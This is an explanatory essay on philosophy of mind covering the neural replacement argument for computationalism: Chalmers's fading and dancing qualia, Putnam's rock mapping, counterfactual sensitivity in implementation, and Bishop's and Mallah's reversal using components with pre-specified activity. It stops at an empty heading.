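# The neural replacement argument for computationalism, and its reversal with components of pre-specified activity

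## What computationalism says, and what it takes to run a computation

The neural replacement argument is a thought experiment in which a surgeon replaces a person's neurons, one at a time, with artificial parts that do the same job, until none of the original neurons remain. The person behaves as before at every stage. The argument gives reasons to think that the person's experience must also last to the end. If it does, then consciousness depends on what the parts of a brain do, not on what they are made of. The argument is best known as support for computationalism, the view that running the right computation is enough for a conscious mind.

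The same reasoning can also be used against computationalism. Suppose the new parts ignore their neighbours and go through a sequence of states that someone worked out beforehand, correct only for this one occasion. Experience should survive this replacement too, for the same reasons, but the finished system no longer computes anything. Either computation is not what matters for consciousness, or the reasoning is bad and computationalism loses one of its main supports. This problem arises only if the finished system really does fail to compute, so this section starts with what computationalism claims and what a physical object has to do to run a computation.

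### Experience, organisation and computation

"Consciousness" here means phenomenal consciousness, which is what it is like for someone to see red, smell coffee or have a headache. Both replacement arguments are about consciousness in this sense. In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2012) distinguishes phenomenal properties from psychological ones such as learning and belief, which he characterises by what they do in a person's mental life. For example, we can describe much of how someone's brain sorts red things from green things without settling how red looks to them.

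A brain's functional organisation is the pattern of cause and effect among its parts. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, specifies such an organisation by the number of components, the states each component can be in, how each component's next state depends on the previous states of all the components and on inputs from outside, and how the outputs depend on the components. This specification doesn't include what the components are made of, so neurons and silicon chips could in principle share an organisation. The same brain has coarser and finer organisations, such as two interacting hemispheres or eighty-odd billion interacting neurons. The one that matters here is fine enough to determine how the person would behave in any situation.

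Functionalism is a family of views on which having a mind depends on functional organisation. Some functionalists, including David Armstrong and David Lewis, think that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role. Chalmers doubts that this works for experience, since a feeling does not seem to be a role, but he still thinks that any system with the right organisation has experience.

Computationalism needs a further step, from organisation to computation. The result is the claim that anything that runs the right computation has a mind, which Chalmers calls the thesis of computational sufficiency. The step could fail even if functionalism is true. The brain's organisation might be continuous in a way that no digital description captures, or it might not be computable at all. In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, Chalmers (1996) grants that neither possibility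 is obviously wrong. He is optimistic because he thinks biological parts can hardly depend on infinite precision, so a finite number of states for each part will probably be enough.

Computationalists also claim that a system has a mind *because* it runs a certain computation. This is a stronger claim than that brains compute, and it distinguishes minds from processes like digestion. Stomachs compute too, in a thin sense, because almost any process matches some simple formal description. But the computation is not what makes the process digestion, since a laptop that runs the same computation digests nothing.

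### Turing's wheel

In the abstract, a computation is a set of formal states and rules for moving between them. These states have no mass or location, so something has to connect them to matter. This connection is called implementation.

A small machine shows how it works. Alan Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, described a wheel that clicks round by 120 degrees once a second, so that it has three resting positions. A lever works a brake that holds the wheel still. In one of the three positions a lamp comes on. Mark Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, labels the positions q1, q2 and q3 and sets out the rules:

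| | q1 | q2 | q3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next state, brake off | q2 | q3 | q1 |
| Next state, brake on | q1 | q2 | q3 |
| Lamp | off | off | on |

A machine of this sort, with finitely many states and a table that determines the next state from the current state and input, is a finite-state automaton. Chalmers defines what it takes for a physical object to implement one. First, the object's physical states must map to the automaton's formal states, and its inputs and outputs must map to formal inputs and outputs. Second, for every transition in the table, being in a physical state that maps to the old formal state and receiving an input that maps to the formal input must *reliably cause* the object to enter a physical state that maps to the new formal state and to produce the right output.

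The wheel's mapping is simple, with each resting angle assigned to one of q1, q2 and q3. Three states and two brake positions give six transitions, and the wheel follows all six. An electronic circuit with three voltage levels and a hold button would also follow them. In this sense, different materials can run the same computation.

A run, or trace, is the sequence of states that the machine actually passes through on a given occasion. If the wheel starts at q1 and the brake stays off, its run over six seconds is q1 q2 q3 q1 q2 q3. With the brake on from the start, the run is q1 q1 q1 q1 q1 q1. Each run shows only part of the table, and most of the problems discussed below come from this difference between a run and the full table.

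### Putnam's mapping

Now take a counter, such as the mileage counter in a car, which goes through the states c1, c2, c3, c4, c5, c6 over the same six seconds. It has no brake and no lamp. Still, it is easy to line the two machines up:

| Second | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | q1 | q2 | q3 | q1 | q2 | q3 |
| Counter | c1 | c2 | c3 | c4 | c5 | c6 |

Suppose we treat the counter as being in q1 when it is in c1 or c4, in q2 when it is in c2 or c5, and in q3 when it is in c3 or c6. It then passes through q1, q2, q3, q1, q2, q3, as the wheel does. If implementing a program only requires the states to follow one another in the right order, the counter is running the wheel's program.

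Hilary Putnam published this trick, in an appendix to his book *Representation and Reality* (1988), as a proof about all ordinary objects. The counter is Bishop's stand-in for Putnam's open physical system, of which a rock is an example. Gravity and radiation from outside constantly disturb a rock, and Putnam argued that it is therefore never in exactly the same total physical state twice. If we divide its history between noon and seven minutes past into seven stretches, we get seven different states, which can play the same role as seven states of a counter. We can then group these states so that the rock goes through any sequence we choose.

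The same trick works for automata far more complex than the wheel. If a brain runs some enormous automaton for an hour, a mapping exists under which a rock goes through the same formal states in the same hour. If running the right computation is enough for a mind, then the rock has a mind, and in fact has every mind that any computation could produce. One must either accept this or give up computationalism, and Putnam gave it up. John Searle reached a similar conclusion less formally when he remarked that the wall behind him was running the WordStar word processor. Mark Sprevak (2012) points out in *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation* that this would also damage ordinary cognitive science, since the computations a brain runs can't explain what is special about it if every brick runs them too.

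Chalmers does not rely on the obvious objection that "c1 or c4" is an artificial state, picked out only to produce the right sequence. Whether something has a mind should be an objective matter, and he sees no objective line between natural and unnatural groupings that could settle it. Real computers also group physical states, since many arrangements of electrons count as the same bit. He thinks the problem is a different one.

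### Transitions that never happen

Putnam's construction reproduces one run, but the table also specifies transitions that don't occur in that run. On Chalmers's account, "if the system is in q1 with the brake off, it goes to q2" is closer to a law than to a report of what happened between noon and seven minutes past. It has to hold however the system came to be in q1, and every entry in the table needs a matching law, including the entries that never come up.

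Rocks tend to fail even for the transitions that do occur. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* describes a rock warming in the morning sun. Its temperature goes from T to T+1 to T+2 to T+3, and one can label these 0, 1, 0, 1 and claim that the rock is repeatedly flipping a bit. But the same rock at temperature T in the evening may well cool. The sun caused the morning's rise to T+1, and the rock's being at T did not.

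The counter does better, since c1 really does lead to c2, but it cannot brake. Suppose we bolt an unconnected lever to its case and label the lever's two positions "off" and "on". With the lever at "on" and the counter at c1, the table requires the machine to stay in q1, but the counter moves to c2, which maps to q2. The counter gets the three brake-off transitions right and the three brake-on transitions wrong, so it does not implement the wheel, even if nobody ever touches the lever.

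Unlike the counter, the wheel has counterfactual sensitivity, meaning it would have responded correctly had its inputs been different. Chalmers thinks this disposition is central to having a mind as well as to computing. He says a wind-up toy or a videotape could go through the same sequence of states as a person but would not be a cognitive system, because it could not have gone through a different sequence. A system can have this disposition without exercising it. Someone who is blind, deaf and paralysed receives almost no input, but their brain would respond in its usual complicated way if something stimulated their optic nerve or visual cortex.

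### Why a state needs independent parts

Chalmers himself showed that this condition is not enough alone. We can treat the wheel's brake as part of the machine's internal state, fixed at its starting setting. The machine then takes no input and has six states, from "q1, off" to "q3, on". A system can implement this machine if it has a clock, meaning anything that reliably runs through a series of states without repeating, and a dial, meaning anything that stays at whatever setting it has. When the dial is at 1, we label the clock's successive states "q1, off", "q2, off", "q3, off" in rotation. When the dial is at 2, we label them all "q1, on", and we use settings 3 and 4 in the same way for the other two braked positions. Every transition now holds, including the unused ones. For example, if the dial had been at 2, the system would have stayed in "q1, on". Most objects contain something that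 can serve as a clock and something that can serve as a dial, such as a mark on a rock, so under this condition most objects implement every automaton that has no input.

If the brake can move during the run, the clock and dial no longer implement the wheel, because the clock carries on regardless. But a strip of paper that records every position of the brake can. Starting from q1, we label the record "off, off" as q3, "off, on" as q2, and so on for every possible record. Whatever the brake does, each new entry then produces a record with the right label. If the strip also has a dial and a lamp that lights when it should, it implements the wheel. Chalmers finds this troubling because it means that two people who behave alike in all circumstances run the same automata so long as each carries a dial and a video camera, and what goes on inside their heads makes very little difference.

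His remedy is the combinatorial-state automaton, in which a state is a list of values, one for each of several components, rather than a single label. The table specifies how each component's next value depends on the others. To implement such an automaton, an object must have a separate physical part for each component, each in its own region of space.

The wheel's table can be written in terms of two switches, left and right, each at 0 or 1, with 00 standing for q1, 01 for q2 and 10 for q3. With the brake off, the left switch takes the right switch's previous value, and the right switch goes to 1 only if both were at 0. With the brake on, neither switch changes. With the brake off, these rules give the sequence 00, 01, 10, 00 and so on. They also determine what happens if someone flips one switch without touching the other, and they cover the combination 11, which the sequence never reaches.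 With the clock and dial, the values of both "switches" would come from the same clock reading, so there is no way to change one and leave the other alone.

Larger machines must meet far more conditions. Chalmers considers an automaton with a thousand components, each with ten possible values. It has 10^1000 possible states, and every one must lead to the right successor. He puts the chance that an arbitrary set of physical states would meet this requirement at less than one in 10^1000 raised to the power 10^1000.

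Philosophers disagree about whether the condition is strong enough, and Chalmers found the first problem with it. Suppose that at each step every component stores a full copy of what all the components held before. Each region then contains enough information to supply any value that a contrived mapping requires. With three components, the records triple in length at every step, and after a hundred steps they are about 5 × 10^47 times their original length. No such object could exist for long, so Chalmers thinks the account gives the right answers for physically possible systems. He admits that the definition still needs a further clause, which he did not have.

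Jacques Mallah, a medical physicist, is more concerned about this. His *Structure and Dynamics in Implementation of Computations* gives an example of a false implementation that uses a weighing scale. The scale holds a row of weights, each twice as heavy as the last, and the presence or absence of each weight represents a binary digit. The pointer's position therefore reveals exactly which weights are there. If we map every position that corresponds to a prime number to 1 and every other position to 0, the scale is "testing for primes", with all its inputs in separate places. All the arithmetic is plainly in the mapping. The computation has only one step, so the example is much more modest than a rock that thinks, but it uses an ordinary device.

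Mallah therefore replaces separation in space with a limit on information. The physical state behind a component's value must not carry information about the earlier values that produced it, beyond what the formal value gives. It must also not carry information about the present values of the other components. The scale's pointer breaks the rule about earlier values. Mallah considers the two rules sufficient but too strict, and adds several exceptions.

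Sprevak argues that Chalmers's account still does not block the triviality arguments, and others would fix the definition differently. In a 2024 proposal described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Neal Anderson and Gualtiero Piccinini require a physical state to carry exactly as much information about the course of the computation as the corresponding formal state. This excludes the counter, because you can infer from c4, but not from q1, that this is the second visit to q1. Oron Shagrir, in *The Nature of Physical Computation*, holds that computing systems must have semantic properties, which rocks lack. Chalmers prefers to keep meaning out of the definition because he wants computation to help explain the mind, and meaning needs explaining as much as anything else about the mind.

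For the replacement arguments, the dispute over independent parts matters less than a condition that Chalmers and Mallah both keep, which concerns what a system would have done in other circumstances. Mallah says explicitly that rules about independence are not enough without this condition, because any row of inert bits could then count as the output of any computation. Bishop attacks the condition, using Putnam's mapping to argue that transitions a system never makes cannot affect what it experiences. A computationalist who accepts his argument again faces the objection that a rock implements any computation. While the brake is off, the wheel and the counter go through the same sequence under the mapping, and the computationalist says that only the wheel is running the program because of what would have happened if someone had pulled the lever.

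## The argument for computationalism: neurons replaced by parts that do the same job

The replacement argument began as an objection to John Searle's Chinese room thought experiment. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows written rules for answering strings of Chinese characters with other strings. People outside take him for a Chinese speaker, but he understands none of it. In *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980), Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for thinking. He said a machine could think only if its internal causal powers matched those of a brain.

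In *The 'causal power' of machines*, a short commentary on Searle's article, Pylyshyn (1980) complained that Searle had not said what the brain's causal powers were. He imagined chips gradually replacing someone's brain cells, each chip producing the same outputs from the same inputs as the cell before it. The person goes on talking exactly as before. But if meaning depends on the material of the brain, the person must at some point stop meaning anything by the words, which become noises that the circuits produce. Pylyshyn found this astonishing and thought it counted against Searle. Searle replied that he had never ruled out a mind made of chips. In his view, experiments would have to settle whether silicon has the right causal powers, and he denied only that running the right program guarantees them.

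Others used the idea in the argument over brain simulation. Some of Searle's critics said that a computer would understand Chinese if it ran a program that reproduced every nerve firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker following a conversation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, Searle replied by imagining that the man in the room has a huge set of water pipes and valves with the same layout as the speaker's neurons. The man opens valves by following the program, and Searle thought it obvious that nothing there understands Chinese. In 1982, Steven Savitt wrote a commentary on this exchange that also discussed "Searle's demon", a creature that stimulates a Chinese speaker's neurons at the right moments after a coating has stopped them from firing by themselves.

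Cuda (1985) addressed physicalists who reject functionalism because it implies that things like the water pipes have experiences. He imagined a pool of homunculi, little people who know a lot of neurophysiology, each with a device that can read and change the state of a neuron. Surgeons remove the neurons of a man called Fred one at a time, and the homunculi take over the neurons' work. Anyone who is sure that Fred was conscious before the surgery and that a brain of homunculi would not be has to explain what happened to Fred's consciousness as his neurons were replaced.

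In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle used the thought experiment himself, describing a patient whose doctors gradually replace his brain with silicon. In one outcome, the patient's experience shrinks to nothing while his behaviour stays the same. In another, he slowly becomes paralysed. Searle had already granted in Scientific American (1990) that a machine made of silicon chips might think, so he did not claim to know which outcome would occur. But the first outcome suited his argument because it separates consciousness from behaviour. Pylyshyn had treated much the same outcome as absurd, but the absurdity still needed an explanation.

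### Fading qualia

In his 1995 paper, Chalmers wanted to get beyond a clash of intuitions. The philosopher Ned Block had pointed out that the population of China, with suitable instructions, could reproduce the functional organisation of a brain, and he found it bizarre that this would produce a group mind. Chalmers replied that it is just as strange for a hundred billion neurons to produce a mind, yet they do. A series of small changes gives the two sides more than intuitions to argue from, because everyone agrees that the first systems in the series are conscious.

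The claim he defends is the principle of organisational invariance. A functional isomorph of a person is a system with the same fine-grained functional organisation as the person, in corresponding states at the same time. (Someone's sleeping twin might share their organisation, but the twin's brain is in different states.) The principle holds that functional isomorphs of a conscious system have the same experiences as it does. Philosophers use the word "qualia" for the qualities of experience, and they call it a case of absent qualia when a functional isomorph of a conscious person has no experience. Chalmers's first argument tries to rule this out:

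1. Suppose that Robot, a silicon functional isomorph of a conscious person, has no experience.
2. A series of systems connects the person to Robot. Each differs from the one before by a single neuron, and each is a functional isomorph of the person.
3. Somewhere in the series, experience either vanishes at a single step or fades over many steps.
4. It does not vanish at a single step.
5. It does not fade over many steps.
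6. So Robot has experience after all, and the supposition was false.

In *Fading qualia and dancing qualia*, a handout for philosophy students, Speaks (2018) reduces the argument to two premises: absent qualia are possible only if fading qualia are, and fading qualia are not possible. The longer version makes it easier to see where an opponent could disagree.

The series in premise 2 starts with the replacement of one neuron by a chip. Each chip in the series is a functional replacement, meaning that it would respond to every possible input as the original neuron would, including inputs that never arrive. Transducers turn incoming electrical signals and ions into digital signals, the chip computes a response, and transducers turn its output back into electrical and chemical signals. When the surgeons replace a neighbouring neuron, the two chips can communicate digitally, so they no longer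 need transducers between them. As the patch of silicon grows, biochemistry remains only around its edge, until no neurons are left. If glial cells, the brain's other main type of cell, turn out to matter, the surgeons replace those too. The senses and muscles stay connected throughout.

Premise 4 says that experience does not vanish at a single step. If it did, surgeons could switch a whole field of experience on and off by switching between one neuron and its chip. The break would have to come at some particular point, and nothing seems to favour 50 per cent silicon over 25. Surgeons could even replace the critical neuron bit by bit, and then replacing a few molecules would end the experience. Chalmers thinks that no known fundamental law has such a jump. Small causes sometimes have large effects, as in nonlinear dynamics, but he notes that the effect still varies continuously with the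 cause. If experience varied in this way, there would be intermediate cases with intermediate amounts of it, so it would fade. He admits that nobody can disprove a sudden break, but he thinks it very unlikely.

### Joe

To see what is wrong with fading, suppose the person at the start of the series is at a basketball game. The uniforms are bright red and yellow, the fans are shouting and the person has a throbbing headache. Chalmers uses the name Joe for a system about halfway along the series. Joe is a functional isomorph of the person, so he says the same things about the game. He exclaims at the bright red uniforms and may complain about the noise.

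But if experience is fading, Joe sees only a faded pink. He hears the shouting as a distant rumble and feels the headache as a slight twinge. He claims to see many shades of red, but several of them look the same to him. The differences between shades must also fade gradually, because if they all disappeared at once, that would be another sudden break.

So Joe would be wrong about almost everything he experiences, with no way of finding out. If making a judgement is a matter of how a state functions in someone's thinking, Joe also *judges* that he is seeing bright red, as well as saying so. He has the same organisation as the original person, so he reasons just as well and isn't confused or distracted. In all familiar cases, a rational conscious being who pays attention can form fairly accurate judgements about its own experience. People with blindness denial are an apparent exception, but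 Chalmers sets them aside because their reasoning is impaired. Chalmers concludes that Joe probably sees bright red, just as he says.

When experience fades in ordinary life, for example as we fall asleep, our functioning changes too, and a drowsy person does not usually believe that he is wide awake and having intense experiences. Similarly, a dog has a less rich experience of colour than we do, and it also tells fewer colours apart. Joe's brain, however, still distinguishes wavelengths of light as finely as before.

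Robot is less of a problem for the sceptic than Joe. If Robot has no experience, then nobody is mistaken when it says "bright red", and the sceptic can treat its words as empty. An argument that considered only Robot would therefore fail. But even the sceptic agrees that Joe is conscious, so in his case someone would be mistaken.

Chalmers offers this as a plausibility argument, not a proof. He grants that Joe's case involves no contradiction and that absent qualia may be logically possible. His claim is about natural possibility, or what the actual laws of nature allow. We can make sense of a world without relativity, but that is no evidence against Einstein's theory. He compares the thought experiment to Schrödinger's cat, which shows what accepting each interpretation of quantum mechanics involves, without refuting any of them. An opponent can still believe in fading qualia by accepting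 that Joe is massively mistaken.

How much this weakens the opponent's position is debatable. Our evidence that rational beings judge their experience accurately comes from beings with ordinary brains. Someone who thinks that neurons matter might expect these judgements to become inaccurate when silicon replaces neurons. Chalmers extends the generalisation from ordinary brains to half-silicon ones, which is reasonable but is exactly what his opponent disputes.

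### Searle's patient, heaps and engineering

Searle's example suggests another way to avoid the argument's conclusion, because the patient knows that his conscious experience is shrinking. When the doctors hold up a red object and ask him what he sees, he wants to cry out that he is going totally blind, but he hears his own voice say that he sees a red object. His knowledge has no effect on what he does.

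Chalmers answers that nothing in the patient's head could account for these new beliefs. In the basketball case, the patient's thoughts would go from "Nice basketball game" to something like "I seem to be stuck in a bad horror movie!" A belief doesn't have to show in behaviour, but unless the patient has an immaterial mind, some process in him should change when his beliefs change that much. Yet his brain functions as it did before. His remaining neurons were there all along, and they are doing what they would have done anyway. The chips can't be the source of his horror either, since Searle is surely not suggesting that the silicon has beliefs of its own.

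Searle could reply that beliefs depend on the brain's material as well as its organisation, which might explain why the patient would lose some old beliefs as his neurons disappeared. But it is harder to see how he would gain a new and accurate one, such as "I'm going blind", from neurons all working normally. Chalmers's answer to this version of fading therefore seems stronger than his case against Joe, who has no new beliefs to explain.

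The paralysed patient is an easier case. If he can't move, the chips are not doing what his neurons did. He is therefore not a functional isomorph of his earlier self, and the principle of organisational invariance does not apply to him.

The replacement argument resembles the sorites, the old puzzle about heaps, but doesn't make the same mistake. In the sorites, a million grains of sand make a heap, and taking one grain away from a heap always seems to leave a heap, so a single grain must be a heap. It would be a similar mistake to argue that replacing all the neurons can't matter because replacing any one of them can't. Chalmers allows that experience could in principle decline little by little, as a heap does. He thinks it doesn't because Joe would then be so badly wrong about his own experience, a problem that doesn't arise for a shrinking heap.

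Other critics say that nobody could carry out the operation. Chalmers replies that we already have artificial arms and legs, and he sees no reason in principle why there could not be an artificial neuron. Even if the chips were too big to fit, he doesn't think we would learn anything about consciousness from that. Gradual replacement would surely be possible between some other pairs of systems, he argues, and it would be odd if organisation determined experience only in those.

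### Dancing qualia

Even if Robot does have experience, it might be the wrong kind. Robot might have a blue experience when it looks at a red apple, but call the apple "red" because that is the word it has always used. Philosophers call this inverted qualia. The fading argument can't rule it out, because the systems in the middle aren't badly wrong about their own experiences. When they say that two colours look different, the colours do look different to them, and when they call an experience intense, it is intense.

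Chalmers therefore has a second argument. Suppose a person has a red experience while looking at an apple and the person's silicon isomorph has a blue one. We replace the person's brain with silicon in ten steps of ten per cent, which gives eleven systems. If the difference at every step were too small to notice, ten unnoticeable differences would add up to the difference between red and blue, and Chalmers thinks red and blue are too far apart for this. So there must be two neighbouring systems whose experiences differ noticeably, meaning that someone who had both could tell them apart. Chalmers supposes that he is one of these systems and calls the other Bill. For simplicity, he lets his own experience be red and Bill's blue. They differ physically in only one circuit, no more than a tenth of the brain, which consists of neurons in Chalmers and silicon in Bill.

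Now suppose surgeons build a copy of Bill's silicon circuit and install it in Chalmers's head as a backup. The silicon and neural circuits receive the same signals, so they stay in corresponding states, but a switch determines which of them affects the rest of the brain. While the neurons are in control, Chalmers sees red, since an idle circuit should make no difference. When someone flips the switch, he becomes more or less the same system as Bill, apart from an idle piece of neural tissue, so he sees blue. The experiences "dance" before his eyes, changing between red and blue with each further flip.

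But he notices nothing, because the silicon circuit sends the rest of his brain exactly what the neurons would have sent, and so he thinks and says what he would have anyway. If inverted qualia are possible, a rational person could stare at an apple while his experience of it went from red to blue and back several times, and never notice. Chalmers finds this much harder to believe than Joe's being out of touch with his experience, because the person with the switch misses a sudden and striking change.

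The dancing qualia argument also works against absent qualia. If Robot had no experience, two neighbouring systems in the series leading to Robot would differ noticeably in how vivid their experiences were, and switching between them would make someone's experience go from vivid to dull and back. The argument therefore supports the same conclusion as fading qualia, that functional isomorphs have experience, and also the claim that they have the same *kind* of experience.

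Chalmers adds that the molecules in our neurons change all the time while the neurons keep doing the same jobs. If experience depended on such details, everyone's experience might already be changing without their noticing. We dismiss this idea because we think we would notice, but someone who accepts dancing qualia can no longer give that reason. An opponent could reply that only a change as large as replacing neurons with silicon affects experience, though Chalmers sees no principled place to draw that line.

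He also suggests that surgeons could in principle carry out the experiment on him. He is sure he would report a constant red, and he thinks this evidence would be hard to dispute. The evidence would be weaker than he suggests, though, because he would give the same report if his experience were dancing.

 The argument has to rest on the premise that a rational, attentive person notices large changes in experience, which critics have since attacked.

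Chalmers thinks that a circuit making up 20 or 25 per cent of the brain, rather than ten, might also be acceptable. If the circuit were half the brain, flipping the switch might create a new person, who would have no earlier experience to compare with the present one. Because the argument proceeds in steps, it can't rule out very small differences, such as one between dark red and a slightly darker red. It also leaves some room for differences that depend on an isomorph's speed or history, or that affect only experiences outside the person's attention. Chalmers finds these possibilities arbitrary. In the case of attention, for example, a patch of green at the edge of someone's vision would have to look red until they attended to it.

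### Homunculi and paper

Neither argument depends on silicon. The surgeons could replace the neurons with homunculi, and if the homunculi didn't fit inside the skull, people of normal size could do the work from outside by radio. Chalmers then supposes that one homunculus takes over a second neuron's job, keeping a written record of each neuron's state, and that this continues until a single homunculus does every neuron's job using an enormous number of notes. The result resembles Searle's man in the Chinese room. Chalmers accepts that this system would have experiences, provided that the marks on paper preserve the causal organisation.

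The homunculus would not have these experiences himself. He only makes sure that each mark has the right effect on the others. In a later discussion (1996), quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chalmers says that we might regard the room as two mental systems in the same physical space. On this view, we cannot infer from the man's failure to understand Chinese whether the larger system understands it.

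Some readers will reject the whole argument for this reason, but they still have to explain what happens to someone whose brain is half neurons and half homunculi. Computationalists can't easily do without the doubling up, because an ordinary computer has a few processors that update many stored values, rather than a separate chip for each neuron. This makes it more like the single homunculus with his notes than like Robot.

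### From organisation to computation

Even if the principle of organisational invariance is true, computationalism does not follow immediately. In Scientific American, Searle distinguished the question whether a machine made of silicon could think from the question whether a machine could think just by running a program. Someone could accept that Robot is conscious and still doubt that its program is what matters. To get from organisation to computation, the argument needs another premise:

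1. Any functional isomorph of a conscious person has the same experiences as the person.
2. There is a computation such that anything that implements it, and is in the right state, is a functional isomorph of the person.
3. So anything that implements this computation, and is in the right state, has the same experiences as the person.

Premise 2 depends partly on what counts as implementing a computation. The premise fails if Putnam's relabelled rock implements the brain's computation, since the rock has nothing like the brain's organisation. Chalmers's combinatorial-state automata are meant to exclude the rock. The table for such an automaton specifies the same things as a functional organisation, so a system that really implements the table has that organisation.

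Premise 2 also requires that a computation can capture everything relevant that neurons do. In his 1995 paper, Chalmers considers the objection that neural function might be uncomputable, so that no chip could do a neuron's job. He sees little evidence for this, and replies that it would not affect the principle of organisational invariance anyway. The principle would simply not apply to silicon, because there would be no silicon isomorphs. This is a good defence of the principle, but it doesn't help computationalists. If neurons did something uncomputable, a functional isomorph in some other material might still be conscious, but no computer could be a functional isomorph just by running a program. Other doubts about whether anything can replace a neuron raise the same difficulty.

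The conclusion applies only to computations that match the brain's organisation in fine detail, so it does not cover a program that produces the same conversation in some other way. Chalmers says only that his arguments support "some of the ambitions of artificial intelligence".

The arguments also do not show that experience is nothing more than organisation. Even if fading and dancing qualia were logically impossible, it would follow only that if one system with a given organisation is conscious, then every system with that organisation is. We know from our own case, not from logic, that some such system is conscious. Chalmers calls his position nonreductive functionalism. He holds that the laws of nature guarantee that the right organisation comes with experience, but that experience may still be something beyond organisation. Computationalists who say that having a mind *is* running a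 computation need an additional argument.

During the basketball game, each chip receives only one series of inputs. To count as a functional replacement, it must also be able to respond correctly to any inputs it could have received if the game had gone differently.

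## The argument against computationalism: parts whose activity is fixed in advance

If experience depends only on what actually happens in a brain, a chip's ability to respond to inputs that never arrive makes no difference to it, and a much simpler part could replace the chip without changing the experience. In 2002 Mark Bishop, a cybernetics researcher at the University of Reading, used this idea to argue against computationalism in *Counterfactuals cannot count* and a longer book chapter, *Dancing with Pixies*. He grants the computationalist claim that a robot with the right program has experiences, then tries to show that a rock would have them too.

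### From R1 to R2

Bishop calls the robot R1. Its program reproduces the fine-grained functional organisation of a conscious system, so by Chalmers's principle R1 is conscious too. R1 looks at a red square that stays in front of its sensor throughout, and repeatedly reports that the square is red.

R1's program has many branch points, where the next state depends on the input. If the sensor had registered green, the program would have taken a different path. Since the square is red, the program takes one path at each branch point and never uses the others. Bishop deletes the unused paths one at a time, each deletion giving a slightly simpler robot, until the program has no branches left. The last robot, R2, goes through the same states as R1 in the same order and also reports a red square. But its program contains only one path, so it would go through those states whatever the input.

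Turing's wheel is a small version of this. If the brake stays off, the wheel never makes the three brake-on transitions in its table. Deleting these one at a time gives three more machines, the last of which has only the transitions that turn the wheel. All four machines go through the same states as long as the brake stays off.

Bishop then asks about the robots what Chalmers asked about Joe. If R1 experiences bright red and R2 experiences nothing, the experience must either vanish at a single deletion or fade over many. Bishop rules out a sudden loss because a single deletion would then end all of the robot's experience. If the experience fades, the red must stop being bright at some point in the series. But the robots on either side of that point differ only in a path that neither takes. Bishop thinks this path could affect experience only if code that never runs had some non-physical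 influence on the robot, which he calls "a form of dualism". He concludes that R2 has the same experience as R1.

Chalmers instead rejected fading because Joe would be badly mistaken about his own experience. Bishop borrows the structure of Chalmers's argument, but he relies mainly on the claim that something that never happens can't make a difference.

### From R2 to a rock

R2's program is a single unbranching sequence of states. R2 has therefore lost its equivalent of the ability to brake, which the standard objection said the car's mileage counter lacked. Bishop thinks that Putnam's mapping, which makes the counter's states match the wheel's, can therefore make a rock's states match R2's. He adds that computationalists can't object to the material, because they already accept that a program goes through the same computational states on any hardware, even the computer made of toilet rolls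 and coloured stones that Joseph Weizenbaum described in 1976.

The whole argument goes as follows:

1. R1 sees red because it runs a certain program on a certain input.
2. A series of robots connects R1 to R2, and each robot lacks one unused path that the robot before it had.
3. Deleting a path that the program doesn't take leaves experience as it was.
4. So R2 sees red.
5. Under some mapping, any open physical system goes through the same computational states as R2.
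6. So any open physical system sees red.

Putnam claimed that every open system implements every finite automaton, but Bishop needs only one run of one automaton over a limited time. R1's experience was supposed to come from that run, so reproducing the run should be enough to produce the experience. The same reasoning applies to any other experience that a program might produce. The result is panpsychism, the view that consciousness is everywhere in matter, and the "pixies" in Bishop's title are the little minds that would then exist everywhere.

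Bishop intends the argument as a reductio ad absurdum, as he explained in the comments on *Panpsychism and definitions of “consciousness”* (2016), a post on the blog SelfAwarePatterns that discussed one of his talks. He doesn't believe in the pixies, and he means the conclusion to be unacceptable so that we reject the first premise.

One objection, which Bishop credits to Douglas Hofstadter, is that we can construct the mapping only after the robot has run, because we need to know which states it went through. Bishop answers that we could run the robot again on the same input. It would go through the same states, which we would now know in advance, and a computationalist would say that it was conscious the second time too. This seems right, so the objection has to rest on something the rock lacks rather than on our ignorance of what the robot will do.

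### The same argument about a brain

Mallah restates Bishop's argument as a change to the usual neural replacement argument. Surgeons again replace small parts of a brain one at a time, but they use fixed-sequence components. These go through a series of states that someone has set in advance, and their outputs are correct only for the situation that actually occurs. Mallah identifies four assumptions, numbered from 0 to 3, which the original argument and the reversed one share:

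| Assumption | Functional replacements | Fixed-sequence components |
|---|---|---|
| 0. The rest of the brain works as before | Yes, whatever inputs arrive | Yes, for the inputs that actually arrive |
| 1. The person can take no mental note of a change | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Since he can't notice a change, his experience does not change or fade | Yes | Yes |
| 3. His experience does not suddenly vanish after a certain number of replacements | Yes | Yes |
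| Conclusion | The material doesn't matter | Counterfactual sensitivity doesn't matter |

Computationalists like the conclusion in the middle column but can't accept the one on the right, because they need counterfactual sensitivity to explain why a rock isn't running the brain's program. If both conclusions follow from the same four assumptions, computationalists have to reject at least one assumption, and the original argument then loses its support.

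Mallah considers which assumption they could give up. Someone might deny assumption 0 by claiming that no artificial part could keep the rest of a brain working normally. But many computationalists think that the brain resembles a neural network running on a classical computer, which implies that its parts are replaceable. The argument could also start from an artificial brain that is already conscious, as it does in Mallah's earlier manuscript, *The partial brain thought experiment* (2009). There, surgeons first replace the neurons with a computer and then replace the computer's parts with fixed-sequence ones. The original argument implies that the first replacement preserves consciousness, so anyone who accepts that argument has to accept the starting point of the reversed one.

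If assumption 1 were false, a person could make a mental note that was not part of his brain's functioning. This seemed to happen to Searle's patient, who knew he was going blind while his brain worked as usual. Mallah thinks it would require an immaterial mind whose activity differed from the brain's, and computationalism does not allow that. Some dualists, including Chalmers, are computationalists, but they expect the mind's activity to correspond to the brain's computation.

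Rejecting assumption 3 would be consistent, but Mallah expects few people to do it. Brains vary widely, so it is hard to believe that consciousness depends on an exact number of normal parts. He concludes that computationalists must reject assumption 2, although many of them have accepted it in the original argument. He himself rejects it because he thinks a person would lose some experiences without noticing if parts of their brain were removed altogether.

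### One history out of 256

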